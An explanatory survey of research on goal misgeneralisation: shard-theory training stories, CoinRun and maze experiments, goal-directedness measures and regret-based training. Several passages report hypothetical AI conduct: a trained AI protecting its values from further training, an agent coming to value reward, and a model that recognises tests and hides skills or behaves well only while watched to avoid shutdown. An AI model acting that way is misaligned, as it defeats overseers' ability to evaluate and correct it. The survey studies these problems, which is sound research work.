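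### Training stories

A training story describes, stage by stage, what a network would learn and why. For example, if the litter-collecting robot presses the reward button by chance early in training, the reward makes pressing more probable, and the robot may start pressing it regularly. Turner would therefore keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. He expects that by then the robot will care about litter and leave the button alone. The prediction therefore depends on when the robot can first reach the button, even if the reward function is the same.

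In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner imagines how developers might train an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. They first train the network to predict a large body of data, including images, which gives it a concept of diamonds. The network then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. After that, policy gradient training begins, with a reward for approaching a diamond. Turner expects the update to connect the network's existing concept of diamonds directly to movements it can already make.

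At this point, "approach shiny objects" would earn the same reward as approaching the diamond. So the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching these. They have to do this early, before the robot understands that it is in training and can behave well for strategic reasons.

The designers then train the AI on harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, each of which ends with a diamond. Because the tasks vary but every reward involves a diamond, training strengthens the diamond shard more than any other. Gradient starvation then helps the designers, because few updates remain to strengthen an unfamiliar concept that might have replaced "diamond". Once the AI understands how training changes it, it tries to protect its interest in diamonds.

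Each stage provides part of the information needed to predict what the network will value. The initial training determines what the network represents, and imitation affects what it tries. The sapphires and chairs make "diamond" a better guide to reward than "shiny", and the order of the stages ensures that diamonds are rewarded before anything more complicated. Turner says that he made up many of the details and that many will turn out to be wrong. He also isn't trying to produce an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, which he thinks would be much harder.

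### Objections to the stories

Nate Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, applies similar reasoning to the same plan and expects a different result. He thinks the AI would learn to care about glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, and being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asks why the AI would learn these values instead of caring about diamonds, when it could learn both. Turner agrees that it is hard to get the diamond shard to form properly, and says this is one of the main ways he expects his story to fail. But he thinks fairly simple interventions could solve the problem, so he sees it as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

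Soares also doubts that a diamond shard would survive once the AI began to reflect on itself. People have conflicting values too, and which one prevails on reflection depends on how they resolve the conflict, so the value that was strongest beforehand may not prevail.

This disagreement shows a weakness in the method. Turner and Soares consider the same rewards and the same stages of training, but neither can say how strong "diamond" would be in the network compared with "glittering". That ratio determined the answer in the two-feature example, where we knew the ratio only because we had chosen it.

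Without measurements of a network's features, we can fit an explanation of what the agent values to whatever it did, as we could with "easier to learn" in CoinRun. If those agents had learned to seek the coin, we could have said that the coin was the one object always present when reward arrived. Turner reports weak to moderate evidence for shard theory in videos of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, but the behaviour was already known. For a proper test, we would measure the features first, predict what the agent will do in a new kind of level, and then run it. Turner hopes that research on the insides of networks will let us decide between theories of how values form.

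In the comments on Turner's essay, Wei Dai describes how an agent might come to value reward after all. He imagines an agent that receives its reward as part of its input. Out of curiosity, it asks whether increasing this number would be a good idea, and answers no. Training might then shift the answer towards yes, because this would bring more reward. Pope replies that training can't anticipate that reward, so no gradient leads towards yes if the agent never explores in that direction. Matthew Gray disagrees. He expects that if some weight in the network already controls how much the agent aims for reward, the gradient will increase it.

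The update rule suggests that each of them is right about a different case. If saying yes is an action, the agent has to say it before training can reinforce it. But the agent doesn't have to try out an internal feature separately, because every success strengthens the feature if it is active and favours the rewarded action, as the first success did for both features in the two-feature example. Turner's answer to Gray is that simpler features, learned earlier, would probably keep this one from being strengthened much. That may be so, but it is another claim about order and strength that needs checking.

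English words may also fail to describe what a gradient update does. We say "coin", but the network may have separate features for yellow things, round things and things that spin. It would then follow some mixture of these, and our description would wrongly predict how the agent responds to a yellow square. Turner raises this objection himself. He isn't certain that his descriptions are legitimate, but he thinks they are better than the usual talk of agents maximising reward, and he has no other concepts to think with. His reply gives us some reason to prefer his descriptions, but not to trust them in detail.

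The account also gives few numbers. Turner expects that a few mistaken rewards would weaken the diamond shard only slightly, and that the damage would grow fairly smoothly with more mistakes, but he doesn't say how quickly. In the comments on his essay, he says he has relatively little idea how to improve a reward function so that the network learns better values, because he doesn't know how rewards map to what it learns. Richard Ngo answers that we don't need the full mapping to suspect that rewarding an agent for lying will make it less honest. Ngo is probably right about a forecast that rough, but the diamond plan needs a more precise one, because it depends on which of several closely related features the network learns. In a later review of the essay, Turner stood by its main lesson but was less committed to predicting which shards will form, because he no longer expected policy networks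 to become agents in their own right.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, which Turner appeals to, could supply some of the missing numbers. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For the two-feature agent, we calculate the kernel by multiplying the matching features of the two inputs and adding the results. Pairing the training input (1, 3) with itself gives 1 + 9 = 10, and pairing it with the test input (−1, 3) gives −1 + 9 = 8.

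Each training step therefore changes the log-odds in the test level by 80 per cent as much as in the training level. Training raised the log-odds there to about 4.6, and 80 per cent of that is the 3.68 we found earlier. When the coin has the stronger signal, the two values are 10 and −8, so every step that makes the agent more likely to go right in training makes it more likely to go left in the test. We could have predicted both results from the kernel and the final training score, without testing either agent.

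The kernel also shows which patterns a network learns quickly. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) divides the error on the training data into components, each with its own rate λ. In an infinitely wide network, the error along a component shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time. If one component has a rate of 1 and another a rate of 0.1, then at time 5 less than 1 per cent of the first component's error remains, compared with about 61 per cent of the second's. In the paper's test on a batch of 512 images of handwritten digits, wider networks followed the predicted path along one component more closely, although the smaller networks seemed to converge faster.

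Turner's argument also depends on the claim that the kernel seems to adapt to the task, so that a network most quickly learns things similar to what it has already learned. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run away from large furry animals. In the diamond story, a network that already has a concept of diamonds should learn to approach them faster than it could learn to pursue something it has no concept of.

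But the simple predictions assume a fixed kernel. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) explains that the kernel stays fixed during training only when the network is infinitely wide. A sufficiently wide network comes close, but the width required can be enormous. One proof that such networks reach zero training error assumes a width that grows with the fourth power of the number of training examples, or roughly a trillion units for a thousand examples. That width is sufficient but may not be necessary, so narrower networks may behave similarly. Other results show that finite networks can efficiently learn some simple functions that the fixed kernel can't.

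Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because these results assume fixed training data, whereas an agent's data change as its behaviour does. A researcher would probably have to measure the kernel repeatedly during training to use it for a real agent. That could give a useful forecast of the next stage of training, but it wouldn't let anyone predict the agent's final values before training starts.

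## How can you tell a missing skill from a different goal?

Testing a prediction about what a network will value means observing what the trained agent does, but a low score in a new situation can have two causes. The agent may have lost the skills it had in training, or it may be using them to pursue a different goal. These causes need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which estimates how good that would be. Improving the transition model should help if the agent lacks skill. But if the reward model is biased, improving the transition model can make matters worse, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

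### Four possible outcomes

Skill and goal can each carry over to a new situation or fail to. When researchers move the coin in CoinRun, an observer could see four things:

| | The goal carries over | The goal doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The skill carries over | The agent gets past the obstacles and collects the coin wherever it lies | The agent gets past the obstacles and runs on to the end of the level without the coin |
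| The skill doesn't carry over | The agent sets off towards the coin but dies or gets stuck on the way | The agent dies or gets stuck, and moving the coin makes no difference to where it goes |

When an agent's skill fails, an observer can rarely tell whether its goal carried over from training. For example, an agent that falls into the first pit leaves almost no evidence of where it was heading.

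Shah and colleagues found both a capability failure and a goal misgeneralisation in a single agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, a partner that visits the spheres in the right order often accompanies the agent, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. The goal misgeneralisation appeared when they left the view alone but brought in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner capably around the obstacles and kept losing reward, doing worse than it would have by moving at random.

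This agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it could in principle have noticed the mistake and updated, as Cohen expects a rational agent to do. It didn't, but it was far less capable than the agents his argument is about.

Success in a new situation can mislead an observer too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. When the researchers tried expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the missing values and worked out the answer. With no unknowns, it asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and when the user answered 6, it gave the correct total.

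Gopher could still do the arithmetic in the new situations. Its behaviour with one or three unknowns fits both the intended goal, "ask for whatever is missing", and the goal "ask at least one question before answering". Testing only those cases would have shown two successes without revealing which goal the model had learned. Only the expressions without unknowns distinguished the two goals. Similarly, when an agent finishes thousands of unfamiliar CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, this shows that it can play, but not whether it is aiming for the coin or for the end of the level.

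### Agents and devices

We could make "still acts competently towards something" precise by asking which kind of explanation fits the behaviour better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path better than saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. For a network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a much shorter explanation than a list of its weights.

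Their test uses an object that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device, in their sense, is a fixed table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and whatever is directly in front. An agent heads for one of the four balloons by a shortest route, apart from some proportion of mistakes. The method works out how probable the observed path is under each explanation, averaging over all possible tables on one side and over all goals and rates of error on the other. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

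P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [ p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ) ]

where τ is the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of moves and observations, p_agt(τ) is its average probability under the agents, and p_dev(τ) is its average probability under the devices.

When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agents than under the devices. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times more probable under the devices. The test also classified an object that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although it could be described as wanting to avoid walls. An agent doesn't have to be perfect to pass the test, since an object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as one.

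The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one trial, the object moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. This path was far less probable under agents with a single fixed goal than under the devices. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the path became more probable under the agents. They accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions and describe the probability as subjective.

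Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralisation on this test. They say a policy misgeneralises if it gets low reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agents than under the devices. To check the definition, they produced four types of trajectory on a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. In the table below, lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

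| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separates the capability failure from the rest. It gives the same probability to the policy with the wrong goal and the policy with the right one, so the observer still needs the reward to tell those two apart.

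Langosco and colleagues scripted these trajectories instead of taking them from a trained network. They used shortest paths for the competent policies and random moves for the incompetent one, which followed its old route only by chance. The results therefore show that the formula gives sensible answers in clear cases. A real network that copes with half of a new level and then flounders would be a harder case. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible prior over goals is generally hard, that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and that the division into agents and devices doesn't naturally suit systems made up of several agents.

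### What the CoinRun agents were heading for

For CoinRun itself, Langosco and colleagues used more direct tests to find out whether "go right" or "go to the end wall" described their agents better. They had trained the agents with PPO, a policy gradient method in which the policy, called the actor, is trained with the help of a critic that estimates future reward.

They first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to assign high value to the place where the coin had been during training. Maps of which pixels influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the researchers caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

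They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned to go to the wall, the agent should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell once it passed through. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both had trained on the same rewards.

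An agent's value estimates can mislead anyone trying to infer its goal. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. The permeable wall was a good test because two descriptions that had not been ruled out predicted different behaviour there.

Even so, "move right" is only the best of the descriptions tested. The agent would go through the wall whether it had a goal of getting as far right as possible or a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. A level in which the only way forward leads left for a while would help to tell these apart, because the agent should take the detour if it has the goal and get stuck if it has the habit.

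### Bringing out a skill by further training

An agent can behave competently and still get low reward without having the wrong goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent can run and jump but has never learned to stop and climb to a ledge, and the coin is now on one. The agent may run past the coin simply because it lacks that skill. Shah and colleagues therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

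They call a model capable of a task in some setting if researchers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. The tuning might be a small amount of further training or, for a language model, a better prompt. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. So goal misgeneralisation requires that, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one.

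One way to check is to train the agent that runs past the coin briefly on levels with the coin in random places, and to train a new network on the same levels for comparison. If the old agent starts collecting coins long before the new one, it already had most of the necessary skill. If it needs about as long, the skill was probably missing. The agent with the flipped view might also recover quickly, but its failure still wouldn't count as goal misgeneralisation, because it wasn't achieving anything else while it was stuck.

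Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional. They set no threshold for "quickly", and brief training may teach a small missing skill rather than reveal an existing one. The speed of recovery also depends on how much reward the new setting offers. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period of near-zero reward. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back on empty land, the agent drove them extinct and had nothing left to learn from. Chopping more slowly presumably takes little learning, so slow recovery here would be poor evidence of a missing skill.

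### Measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its actions, compared with guessing at random. They allow for incompetence by considering agents at every level of ability and keeping the one that predicts best. For a single decision, the score is

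max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

where E stands for the average over what the system does, n is the number of available actions, and π_β(a | s) is the probability that an agent with this goal would choose action a in situation s. The number β controls how reliably that agent picks the better action.

For example, suppose a mouse has to go left or right, and goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so would one that always ran away from it, because reliable avoidance is equally goal-directed by this measure.

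The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a grid with a cliff along one side and enlarged the target area in steps. The policies stayed optimal, but their score for the true reward fell because more and more policies would have done well. When the algorithm could search for the goal, the score stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest part of the target, and a narrower goal than the true one explained this better. An easy test therefore gives little evidence of a goal, and a search for the best-fitting goal may return one that the designers never rewarded.

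Like the training score, the measure can't distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end" on the original CoinRun levels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour after the distribution shifts, but they leave this to future work. They also warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable. And if the goal can refer to the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

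Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate skill from effort. They compare how well a model does with how well it would do if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

Here R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result predicted if the model fully used its abilities. A model whose towers averaged 16.5 cm would score 0.5 if random choices averaged 15 cm and full use of its abilities were predicted to give 18 cm.

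Predicting R_full is the difficult part, and the researchers did it by testing each skill separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

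They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it measured each block only once and built a poor tower. Someone who saw only the tower might have concluded that the model couldn't measure blocks.

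A low score on this scale suggests that a model has a skill it isn't fully using, but doesn't show what the model is pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measurement. The method also assumes that the model understands how the smaller tasks fit together, and that it tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one.

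Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square on grids written out as text. Reflecting the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the model's performance. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. On other grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

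This resembles the behaviour of the agents that collected keys they couldn't use, but those agents had learned about keys from rewards in the same game. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B had learned to associate keys with progress in games during its own training, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always override that association.

They also raise the possibility, which the four outcomes leave out, that an agent has the right goal and skills but is wrong about where things are. They decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of its suboptimal moves would have been optimal if the map had been correct. That figure probably overstates how much mistaken beliefs explain, because on a fairly open grid about half the possible moves lead towards any given square.

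Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If a mouse runs to the cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a measure can compare only the goals that someone has written down. If the maze contains no cheese, every path does equally well, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, which quickly makes the calculation unmanageable. They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't a property of the system alone.

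Orseau and colleagues had already accepted much of this. It is only a limited problem for prediction, because predicting what the mouse will do next requires only a description that keeps working in new mazes. But the observer still has to decide how finely to describe the goal, and a higher score in the old maze won't settle that. The observer has to replace the cheese with something else and see what the mouse does.

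### Why language models are harder to test

A language model's behaviour depends on its prompt, which makes both its skill and its goal harder to identify. When Everitt and colleagues added an instruction encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what its abilities would have allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. By Shah and colleagues' definition, a skill that appears only under a better prompt is still a capability. But the prompt also specifies what the model should aim for, so a prompt that brings out the skill may also change the goal.

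It can also be unclear what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and answered harmful ones the same way, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers. If they did, the model was doing what the ratings favoured. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

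Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal could behave well, or deliberately fail an evaluation, whenever this would serve its goal. Shah and colleagues imagine two systems that behave identically throughout training. One does what its designers intended, while the other has a different goal but knows that they may shut it down if it misbehaves.

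If a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, researchers cannot take any of the four outcomes at face value. The model may be hiding a skill it appears to lack, or pursuing the intended goal only while it believes someone is checking. Separating the intended goal from a proxy usually requires an unusual situation, which is more likely to look like a test. Researchers can make tests resemble ordinary use and compare the model's behaviour in both. Brief training that rewards success may also expose a withheld skill, if the model sometimes uses that skill during the training. The amount of distortion depends on how often the model recognises a test and whether it then acts differently, and researchers have to measure these separately. The CoinRun agents do not pose this problem, because nothing in their training gave them a reason to distinguish a test from any other level.

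### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence below run from the most to the least useful for deciding whether an agent has a different goal.

1. Competent behaviour in several situations where the candidate goals require different actions. This can rule out a candidate, as the permeable wall ruled out "stay at the wall" for the CoinRun actor. A choice between two objects is the simplest version. It can't rule out a goal that nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises the test may defeat it.
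2. Fast recovery after brief further training, compared with a new network. This indicates that the agent already had most of the skill, but it doesn't reveal what the agent was pursuing before. Slow recovery may mean only that the new setting offered little reward to learn from.
3. Good performance on the separate parts of a task that the agent does badly as a whole. This suggests that the agent isn't using skills it has. It may also have failed to see how the parts fit together.
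4. A high score for goal-directedness. This shows that a goal explains the behaviour better than chance or a fixed set of reactions does. A competent agent with the wrong goal can score as high as one with the right goal, and the result depends on which goals and variables the observer included.
5. The critic's estimates and other signals from inside the network. These can suggest goals worth testing, but the CoinRun critic valued a wall that the actor ran straight through.
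6. A high score in a new situation where the proxy still coincides with the intended goal. This shows that the skill carried over, and leaves the goal as uncertain as it was in training.
7. A low score without any record of what the agent did. This could come from a missing skill, a different goal or a mistaken picture of the situation.

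## How much does variety in the training environments change the learned goal?

Levels with a moved coin can reveal what an agent has learned, and including them in training can also change what it learns. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by keeping the reward function fixed and varying how many training levels had the coin in a random place. The original levels differed in their platforms, gaps and enemies, but not in the coin's position.

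### A small share of moved coins

When the coin was randomly placed in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the test, where its position was always random. Larger shares helped further. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, used shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 per cent and also found that failures fell as the share rose.

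The researchers counted a run as a failure if the agent reached the end of the level without touching the coin, and recorded deaths and stuck agents separately. Their baseline was the failure rate of an agent that can't see the coin and touches it only by accident. Agents that had never seen a moved coin in training did only slightly better than the baseline, but moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels brought failures far below it. The experiment doesn't show whether a smaller share would be enough, because the researchers tested nothing between 0 and 2 per cent.

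Even a small share of levels with moved coins can matter. In the two-feature example, an agent that had learned mainly from the end of the level still went left 2.5 per cent of the time when the coin was on the left. If such levels make up 2 per cent of training, the agent is rewarded for following the coin rather than the end in only one episode in 2,000. Early in training, when it still goes left half the time, the rate is one in 100. Over a long training run, either rate gives some pressure towards the coin, whereas training with no moved coins gives none.

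### Moving the cheese a short way

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where a mouse earns reward by reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a square region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese's position.

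Once the region is several squares wide, the cheese is rarely in the corner itself, so nearly every training level separates the two goals. Only a few levels did so in CoinRun, yet the CoinRun agents learned the intended goal more readily. Much of the difference is probably due to how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy. A mouse that heads for the corner and then takes any cheese it finds nearby might waste four steps, which loses it about 0.4 per cent of the reward at the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward for that level. To predict how strongly a set of levels will discourage a proxy, one needs to know how much reward the proxy loses on the levels that separate the goals, as well as how common those levels are.

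### Keys and chests

The proxy was a place in CoinRun and the maze, but in the game with keys and chests it was collecting keys, a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. Only opening a chest earned reward, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

The agent could therefore use only half of the keys in the test, but it collected them all before opening the last chests. Koch and colleagues point out that these detours delay the reward and so reduce the agent's discounted return. The screen also displays the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures while chests remained unopened.

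The most chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, each key lets it open one more chest. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, every key after the third is useless. An agent trained only on levels like the first could treat every key as valuable without losing much reward.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys, instead of learning when they are useful, because the proxy was denser than the intended goal. Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random, so it picks up keys more often than it finds a key and then a chest. Since every reward follows a key, the critic can learn that holding one predicts reward. The training algorithm then uses the critic's estimates to reinforce picking up keys, even in episodes where the agent hasn't yet reached a chest. To learn that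 a key is worthless when it already has enough, the agent would need experience with spare keys, which were scarce in training.

Koch and colleagues add that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy if the true reward is hard to predict without it. Keys fit this description well, because an agent gets no reward from a chest without one. But the experiment changed only the ratio of keys to chests between training and testing. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary how often the agent encounters the proxy while keeping the rest of the game the same.

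### Why average reward tolerates rare mistakes

All these remedies require someone to know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training objective that would lead an algorithm to find them. It is based on regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level:

Regret(π, L) = max over π′ of V(π′, L) − V(π, L)

Here V(π, L) is the average return of policy π on level L, and π′ ranges over all possible policies. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away, outside the corner, and reaching it earns 1, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. The best possible return is about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98. On a level with the cheese in the corner, the same mouse takes the shortest route, so its regret is zero.

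Standard training maximises average return, so it penalises the proxy on distinguishing levels such as the one with the distant cheese. But if only 1 per cent of the levels are like that one, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best possible average return by slightly less than 0.01. Training that ends within 0.02 of the best possible average could therefore produce this mouse, which is consistent with the earlier theorem on average return.

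Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. We can picture a second algorithm, the adversary, that always picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps picking levels where the cheese is far from the corner. The mouse's regret on those levels is 0.98, however rare they were in the original mixture, so a tolerance of 0.02 now excludes its policy.

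Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible true return in deployment. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally on every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
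3. Its average regret is then at most ε over any mixture of those levels, including the mixture it meets in deployment.

The proof doesn't depend on which proxy the agent might learn, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The converse also holds, since a policy within ε of the best on every possible mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell levels apart. If the cheese may be behind either of two identical doors, no policy can choose the right one every time. Some regret is unavoidable on those levels, and minimax training puts no pressure on the agent to reduce its regret below that amount on others. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the levels with the highest regret.

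The adversary should look for high regret rather than low return, because an adversary that minimises return can choose mazes where walls cut the cheese off completely. Every policy earns zero in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried adversaries that minimised return, unsolvable mazes made up around 80 per cent of the stored levels for most training mixtures, and the resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

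### The experiments with regret

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the proxy was the top left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese lay on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing levels, and reaching either object ended the episode. In the third, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and included 0 and 100 per cent for comparison.

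They first trained agents with domain randomisation, which draws levels from the fixed mixture and maximises average return. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels this training needed in each game, along with the CoinRun result.

| Game | Proxy | Share at which agents mostly pursued the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Going right | 2%, the smallest positive share tested |
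| Cheese in the corner | The corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents in the grid games still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they hadn't lost their skills. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore isn't a general rule. In these games, you can predict the learned goal fairly well from the reward function once distinguishing levels are common, but near the threshold you also need details of the game and the training method.

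The agent's input is one of these details. In the game with the dish, the researchers deliberately encoded the dish's position six times in the network's input and the cheese's position only once. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares, but extra copies of the dish's position made it much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. This may be because, as in the two-feature model, six equally strong copies of a signal each acquire a weight, so together they influence the decision six times as much as one copy.

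The researchers then tried two methods that approximate minimax regret. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the altered levels if their estimated regret is high. It can therefore turn one useful level into many similar ones.

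In the game with the cheese in the corner, every version of these methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of each level's highest possible return, remained robust in all three games at every positive share tested, including one distinguishing level in 100,000. In most cases the adversary greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels that the agent trained on.

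Training for longer was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. In the game with the dish, domain randomisation with a share of 0.1 per cent gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem on average return, since longer training should reduce the tolerance. At lower shares, 1,500 million steps of domain randomisation didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Those methods took about twice as long to run per training step, because they also had to play levels to estimate regret, but they still needed much less time overall.

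### Where practice falls short of the theorem

The best possible return can be calculated exactly only because the games are small. For keys and chests, this meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level. Where an exact calculation isn't feasible, a training method has to estimate the best possible return. The practical version in these experiments used the highest return from any attempt at the level so far.

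That estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but has only ever opened one. The estimate puts the best possible result at one chest, so an agent that always opens one appears to have no regret. Its true regret, ignoring discounting, is two chests. The adversary then discards a level the agent could have learned from. In the keys and chests game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The researchers suggest that biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than simple replay because ACCEL has more freedom to alter levels.

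The researchers also tested successful mice on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, and some failed at isolated positions. A good average score on distinguishing levels can hide these failures, although better methods and larger shares of such levels generally left fewer of them.

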